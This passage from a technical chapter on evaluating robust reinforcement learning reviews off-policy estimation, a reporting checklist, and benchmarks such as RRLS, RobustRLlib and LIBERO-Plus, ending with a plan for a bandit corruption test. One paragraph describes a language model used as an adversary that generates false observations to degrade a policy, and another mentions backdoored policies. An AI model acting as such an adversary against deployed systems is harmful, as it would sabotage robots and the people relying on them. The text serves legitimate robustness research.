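If each episode contains several decisions, the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its decisions. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random and the new one always has a definite choice. Only one episode in 1,024 agrees with the new policy for ten steps, so a log of 10,000 episodes contains about ten useful ones. At twenty steps it would probably contain none. The effective number of records,

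$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

gives a warning. If one episode has weight 91 and nine others have weight 1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.2, so the estimate rests on practically one episode.

To reduce the variance, an estimator can weight each reward only by the decisions made before it, so that early rewards have moderate weights. Another approach fits the new policy's $Q$ function to the log, which avoids products of probability ratios but can give wrong results where the log has little data. Doubly robust estimators combine a fitted model with the weights. Blanchet and colleagues point out that, despite their name, these estimators protect against errors in the reward model or the recorded probabilities, but not against a changed environment.

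To allow for a change, the builder can apply the robust Bellman equation to the new policy and replace the maximum over actions with the policy's own choice. The result depends heavily on whether the radius of the uncertainty set applies to each step or to the whole episode. Suppose a task needs five successes in a row, each with probability 0.8, so that the policy completes it 33% of the time. A radius of 0.105 lowers this to 8% if it applies to each step and to 13% if it applies to the whole episode. A radius for the whole episode is often more realistic, but the set is then no longer rectangular, which makes the robust value harder to compute.

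### A reporting checklist

1. **Conditions:** the threat specification, and which of its conditions each method met in training.
2. **Scores:** the nominal score and the score at every severity level in the task's own units, with the anchors for any normalisation.
3. **Summaries:** the mean with its weights, the worst condition, and the average of the worst fraction.
4. **Safety:** the share of episodes that break each limit, next to the return.
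5. **Learning after a change:** the whole curve, the largest drop, the share of runs that recovered, and a comparison with runs in which nothing changed.
6. **Uncertainty:** the number of training runs, the score of each run, and intervals that treat runs as the sample.
7. **Selection:** the rule for choosing checkpoints, the training budget and the number of settings tried for each method.
8. **Baseline:** the method's own base learner, with the same budget and the same test episodes.
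9. **Logged data:** the old policy's action probabilities, the effective number of records, and the radius with its distance and whether it applies per step or per episode.

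## Choosing a benchmark and reading its results

If builders write all their own tests, their scores can't be compared with anyone else's. A benchmark supplies fixed tasks, test conditions and scoring rules, so different groups can compare results. But somebody else chose those conditions, and a high score is useful only if they resemble the builder's own threat specification.

### Six benchmarks for control tasks

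The Real-World RL (RWRL) Suite (Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2020) tests policies under practical difficulties such as delayed signals, alone and in combination. ODRL (Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tests policies transferred between environments with different dynamics. RoAd-RL tests how well filters defend against attacks on observations. The table follows a comparison by Chen and colleagues, which uses four elements: observations, actions, transitions, and rewards or costs.

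| Benchmark | Elements changed | Delays | Changed scene or task | Combined shifts | Robust methods evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWRL | 3 of 4 | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| RRLS | 2 of 4 | No | No | Partly | 4 |
| ODRL | 1 of 4 | No | No | No | 0 |
| Robust-Gymnasium | 4 of 4 | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| RoAd-RL | 1 of 4 | No | No | No | 0 |
| RobustRLlib | 4 of 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 |

Chen and colleagues built RobustRLlib and chose the table's columns, in which it gets full marks. RoAd-RL has a zero in the last column because that column counts training methods, not filters. The table also measures only breadth. RRLS changes fewer things than RobustRLlib, but its published comparison uses ten training runs per method instead of five and searches a whole grid of physical parameters for the worst combination.

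### RRLS: the worst case within known ranges

RRLS contains six simulated robots. For most, the user can vary one, two or three physical parameters. In the hardest setting for the four-legged ant, the torso's mass ranges from 0.1 to 3.0 (normally 0.33) and the masses of the two front legs from 0.01 to 3.0. The software lays a grid over these ranges, runs the trained policy at every point, and reports the lowest and the average return. With ten values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 environments. The masses stay fixed throughout each episode, so the test avoids the impossible combinations that a rectangular uncertainty set allows.

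Zouitine and colleagues trained five algorithms, all based on TD3, on five of the robots for 5 million steps each. On their scale, 0 is the score of plain TD3 and 1 is the score of M2TD3, which searches for the worst parameters during training.

| Method | Worst point of the grid | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
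| Action-robust training | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case performance and domain randomisation had the best average performance, as their training objectives would suggest. Both methods trained on the ranges that the grid covers, so the result does not show how they would perform outside those ranges. Action-robust training did worse than no defence, but it trained policies to handle altered commands, whereas the test changed masses and friction.

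The averages hide large differences between robots. In the worst case, domain randomisation scored 1.07 on the half-cheetah and only 0.06 on the ant. It beat RARL on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker and lost to it on the other two. (The text of the paper states this the wrong way round, so the numbers are the safer guide.)

The scale is unreliable on the humanoid, where the gap between TD3 and M2TD3 is small compared with the noise. Their scores there have standard deviations of 2.27 and 3.32 units. If these describe the variation across the ten training runs, the 1-unit difference has a standard error of about 1.3, so it could easily be chance. The humanoid also accounts for most of action-robust training's poor worst-case average, which would be −0.18 without it.

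### Robust-Gymnasium: many tasks, few comparisons

Robust-Gymnasium has over sixty tasks in eleven groups, including simple games, dexterous hands, kitchen chores and a humanoid. Nine tasks have safety limits, and twelve have several agents controlling one body together.

Gu and colleagues' experiments cover much less than their software supports. They ran each family of algorithms on only one or a few tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the families against each other. On the half-cheetah task, PPO's return fell quickly as they added more noise to its observations or actions, and it fell further when the noise was present only in testing and not in training. OMPO, a method designed to handle changing dynamics, lost much of its return when gravity and wind, or the robot's shape, varied over time.

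Two tasks changed correlated features, such as the distance to a door and the height of its handle. A method called RSC learned steadily on both, while ATLA and a third method did worse. RSC is designed for this problem and rewrites past experience to break accidental correlations. ATLA is designed for false readings, so its weaker results here are little evidence of how well it handles them.

Some disturbances appeared to help. PCRPO, an algorithm for tasks with safety limits, did better with noise in training than without, and PPO sometimes scored higher in a clean test after training on noisy rewards. Noise may have made these learners explore more, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain these results. A builder should repeat the result with more runs before adding noise on purpose.

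Gu and colleagues also used a language model as the adversary, giving it a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and having it return a false state for the policy to act on. These false states lowered PPO's return on the ant task more than uniform noise of the same range did. Random noise is a weak baseline for an attack, though, and they did not compare the language model with a learned adversary like ATLA's.

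### RobustRLlib: methods and protocol

RobustRLlib combines 6 standard algorithms with 17 robust ones under one interface. The table lists the robust algorithms. A "learned model" is a network that predicts what the environment will do next.

| Method | Mechanism | Intended for | Base learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFQI (offline) | Worst-case Bellman update | Transitions | Its own |
| RORL (offline) | Keeps actions and values similar around logged states | Observations | SAC |
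| RAMBO, ROMB (offline) | Learned model that drifts towards harmful transitions | Transitions | SAC, IQL |
| FWM, PLR-PVL (offline) | Trains on futures several steps long from a learned model | Transitions | IQL |
| ATLA | Learned observation adversary | Observations | PPO, IQL |
| ATLA-SA | ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty | Observations | PPO |
| RSC | Rewrites experience to break accidental correlations | Scene or task | SAC, IQL |
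| RARL | Adversary that applies forces | Transitions | PPO, TRPO |
| Domain randomisation | Random physical parameters | Transitions | SAC, PPO |
| RAMU, SPiDR | Cautious reward and cost estimates; penalty where simulators disagree | Transitions, with a safety limit | PPO |

ATLA and RSC each come in an online and an offline version, and RARL and domain randomisation each come with two base learners, which brings the total to 17.

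The main comparison uses 220 of the 273 test conditions, half for online and half for offline methods, and covers walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. Another 44 isolate single sources of disturbance, and the remaining 9 test combined shifts. Separate tests cover a humanoid, a robot arm that opens a drawer, and a two-armed robot that follows camera images.

In the main comparison, Chen and colleagues trained each of 20 algorithms five times, froze the policies, and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition, for a total of 220,000 episodes. They used the same random draws for every policy. The offline methods learned from about a million recorded steps per task, mostly generated by mediocre policies, so their scores also depend on the quality of that data.

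### What the ten-point lead consists of

On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a good one, robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level of shift and 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups scored lower as the shifts grew. The smaller lead alone does not show that the robust methods became less effective, because their relative advantage could have stayed the same. For example, hypothetical scores of 70 and 59.7 at the mildest level and 35 and 29.9 at the most severe would produce these leads, with the robust score 17% higher at both levels.

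The comparison almost entirely tests changes in transitions. Of the 220 conditions, 212 change gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction, engine power or wind. The other 8 alter the robot's commands. None alters its observations, so the headline figure does not measure robustness to a faulty sensor.

The robust group also has a larger share of methods that learned online (six of 14, compared with two of six in the standard group), and the online and offline halves use partly different tasks. If online methods scored 20 points higher in general and every method counted equally, the larger share alone would put the robust group nearly 2 points ahead.

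Comparing each robust method with its own base learner on the same tasks is fairer, but only 10 of the 14 robust methods have a base learner to compare with.

| Group | Methods compared | Gain over own base learner | 95% interval | Gain over all standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC (online) | 3 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Domain randomisation, RARL | 2 | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 9.6 |
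| Changed learning rule (offline) | 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 2.9 |
| Changed data (offline) | 1 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 7.6 |
| Learned futures (offline) | 3 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 9.8 |

The online gains are probably real, though about a third to two fifths smaller than the comparison with all standard methods suggests. Two of the three offline intervals include zero. Two of the offline "groups" are also single algorithms, the offline versions of ATLA and RSC, so their results can't be used to judge a whole approach. All the intervals reflect only variation between training runs on these tasks, not how much the gains would change with other tasks.

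### Who trained for longer, and on what

Chen and colleagues name ATLA-SA as the strongest online method and RORL as the strongest offline one. These methods also trained the longest. ATLA-SA trained about two and a half times as long as plain PPO, and RORL had 3 million updates on the walking and door tasks, where most other offline methods had 1 million. Adding a PPO baseline trained for as long as ATLA-SA would show how much of ATLA-SA's lead comes from the extra training.

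Domain randomisation has a different advantage, because its training range (multipliers of 0.9 to 1.1) already includes the mildest tests on the three walking robots, which make up half of the six online tasks. In the reaching and maze tasks, even the mildest test lies outside the training range. Results from the second level and beyond, or from those two tasks, show how the method copes with new conditions.

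### Does a method do best at what it was designed for?

Chen and colleagues conclude from the 44 conditions with a single source of disturbance that the disturbance a method was designed to handle does not reliably predict its strengths. Domain randomisation with SAC did best under changed dynamics and late commands, and ATLA-SA did best under false observations and altered commands.

These online results fit the labels fairly well. Domain randomisation is meant for changed dynamics and ATLA-SA for false observations, and each led in its own category. No method in the library is meant for altered commands or delays, so a method designed for something else had to come first there. The results for the offline methods support the conclusion better, because the leading method varied from source to source.

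Nearly all of these tests also use one robot, the hopper. The benchmark's worst-case observation tests search within a small radius of the true reading for the false one that most changes the policy's action. In the original ATLA study, a learned adversary did far more damage to an undefended hopper than this kind of attack did. Chen and colleagues also write that their search needs a policy without memory. The winner, ATLA-SA, has memory, so it is unclear how strong an attack it faced.

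The base learner can matter as much as the defence. Off-policy methods such as SAC generally scored higher on the walking robots, while on-policy methods such as PPO scored higher in the online maze and car racing. On a navigation task, using the method that scored best on the walking robots could hurt performance more than leaving out the defence.

### Combined shifts and safety limits

Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and RORL under several shifts at once. For the hopper, they changed friction, masses and motor strength, and added pushes, noisy commands, and delays of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds). For a pushing arm, they changed the dynamics, added sensor noise and made the control rate irregular. Both methods fell below half of their nominal scores.

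Single shifts caused much of that damage. Delay alone reduced the hopper's score by about two thirds, because a walking robot tends to fall over when its commands arrive late, and the changed dynamics did even more harm. A combined score below half therefore does not show that the shifts made each other worse. The pushing arm's conditions were also extreme, with joint damping of up to 1,800 times its normal value.

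On the drawer task, PPO with domain randomisation nearly always succeeded but never stayed within the limit on joint strain. The comparison with SPiDR was uneven, because SPiDR trained with that limit and the PPO policy did not. The race-car tests by As and colleagues are stronger evidence against domain randomisation, because both methods trained with the task's limit.

A high return was also a poor guide to safety on a humanoid. When commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. Chen and colleagues gave each method the same amount of training on these two robots, but trained each method only three times.

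### Policies that act on images and instructions

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs motor commands. Most of these models learn by copying demonstrations. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for testing these models, and the better ones succeed more than 90% of the time.

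In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven things about these tasks: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise, and the layout of the objects. Their benchmark has 10,030 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the ten models they first tested.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
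|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| The same, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-Fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Success on the unchanged tasks was a poor predictor of success on the changed ones. π0-Fast was the weakest of these five on the unchanged tasks but handled a moved camera best. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not reflect how well current models perform.

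Fei and colleagues moved only the outside camera, by up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its distance, which are large changes although they call them modest. A model with a second camera on the robot's wrist kept one undisturbed view, which probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows. The table does not include results for a misaligned wrist camera.

The models' tolerance of new wording was misleading too, because a policy that ignores an input will look robust to any change in it. When the researchers removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks and clearly worse only on long ones. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. This resembles the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. In training,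 the scene alone was often enough to identify the task, so the model could often succeed without learning to use the instruction.

LIBERO-Plus also sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels, based on how often four of the models succeeded rather than on the size of the change, so scores for those four have to fall from level to level. For a new model, the levels show whether the same tasks are hard for it. To get a true severity curve, the builder still has to plot success against the size of the change, in degrees or centimetres.

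### Testing two changes at once

Fei and colleagues measured whether pairs of changes do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for each change alone, and $s_{11}$ for both. Their measure has the same sign as

$$s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}$$

The measure is zero when each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time in normal conditions, 60% with a moved camera and 80% in poor light. If the measure were zero, the policy would succeed $0.6\times0.8/0.95$, or about 51%, of the time with both changes. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, the measure is negative, which means the two changes together do more harm than their separate effects predict.

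Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each condition and found consistently negative values. Tests that change one condition at a time would therefore make this model look safer than it is. They conclude that robustness cannot in principle be broken down into separate factors, but one model is limited evidence for such a general claim. The calculation is easy to repeat, and a builder could apply it to the hopper's delays and friction, where the published result leaves the question open.

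### Why varied images do not prepare a robot for hardware faults

To see whether training could help, Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs from their generator of changed tasks. Overall success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and with image noise from 78.6% to 89.3%. With a different starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. (The paper gives the camera result as 37.2 points ahead of the next best model. That is the gain over the model's own starting point, and its lead over π0-Fast is 27.7 points.)

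A likely reason is that a new camera angle or a darker room doesn't change the correct movement, so the policy only has to learn to give the same command for many different images. A different starting pose requires a different movement, which is harder to learn from demonstrations that mostly begin in the same place.

Hardware faults can also change which command is correct for a given image. Suppose an arm is 10 cm from a cup and the policy always commands a movement equal to the observed distance. If a weak motor carries out only 80% of each command, the gap shrinks from 10 cm to 2 cm, then to 0.4 cm, and the arm reaches the cup. If instead a joint slips so that every movement ends 1 cm short, the arm moves 9 cm, leaving a 1 cm gap. The policy then commands 1 cm, and the arm does not move. The policy would have to command 2 cm to reach the cup, but on a healthy arm in the same position,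 that command would knock the cup over.

Varying colour, light or viewpoint cannot teach the policy which of the two arms it has. It needs training in which commands sometimes fail, and a memory of what its last commands achieved, like the recurrent policy that Peng and colleagues trained to push a puck. This conclusion is based on how the policies work rather than on a measured result, because LIBERO-Plus's seven changes do not include hardware faults.

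The closest measurements come from RobustRLlib, where Chen and colleagues disturbed the images and hardware of a two-armed robot controlled by the π0.5 model as it inserted a battery into a computer mouse. At the largest disturbance levels, the model kept 95% of its nominal score under changed gravity but only 33% under image blur. Brightening changed the image about seven times as much as blurring did but barely lowered the score, so the size of a change in the image is a poor guide to its effect.

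This result does not show that hardware faults are harmless, because the score measures how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not whether they inserted the battery. A slip of a few millimetres could ruin the task with little effect on the score. The result also covers only one model and one task.

### Matching the benchmark to the threat

| Threat | Where to start | What the builder should add |
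|---|---|---|
| Mass or friction within known limits | RRLS | Ranges measured on the real robot, and values beyond them |
| A move to an environment with other dynamics | ODRL | The sizes of change expected in use |
| Late readings or commands | RWRL, RobustRLlib | Delays from the robot's own logs |
| False observations | RoAd-RL, RobustRLlib | An adversary trained against the finished system |
| Several shifts at once | RobustRLlib | Each shift alone and each pair |
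| A safety limit | RobustRLlib, Robust-Gymnasium | The same limit in every method's training |
| Several agents | Robust-Gymnasium | Faults in one agent as well as in all |
| New camera views, light or wording | LIBERO-Plus | Instructions that ask for something else in the same scene |
| False records in a log | The D4RL corruption protocol | False records concentrated in the thinnest groups |

These benchmarks do not cover some threats well. None of them includes policies with planted triggers, so work on finding backdoors needs a collection like the one from the TrojAI challenge. LIBERO-Plus freezes its policies before testing, as RobustRLlib does in its main comparison, so neither measures how fast a learner recovers after a change.

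Corrupted bandit feedback is missing as well. The nearest tests are those in which Gu and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, disturb the rewards during training. Gu and colleagues add random noise. Chen and colleagues add noise or a constant, or release the rewards late. Neither has an adversary with a budget who makes the best action look bad, which is the attack that defeats UCB. The news site's builder would have to write that test, but bandits are cheap to simulate:

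1. Set up articles with known click rates close to the site's own, so that the regret in genuine clicks is known exactly.
2. Run the learner with honest clicks, next to UCB and Tsallis-INF, to find what its protection costs.
3. Attack it in several ways: spend the whole corruption budget at the start, flip clicks at random, and lower the best article's clicks after seeing what the learner chose.
4. Raise the budget in steps from zero to twice the expected amount, and plot the regret against it.
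5. Repeat each setting a few hundred times and report the worst tenth of the runs as well as the mean.
6. Include a run in which readers' interests really change and nobody attacks, to check that the learner does not mistake the change for an attack.
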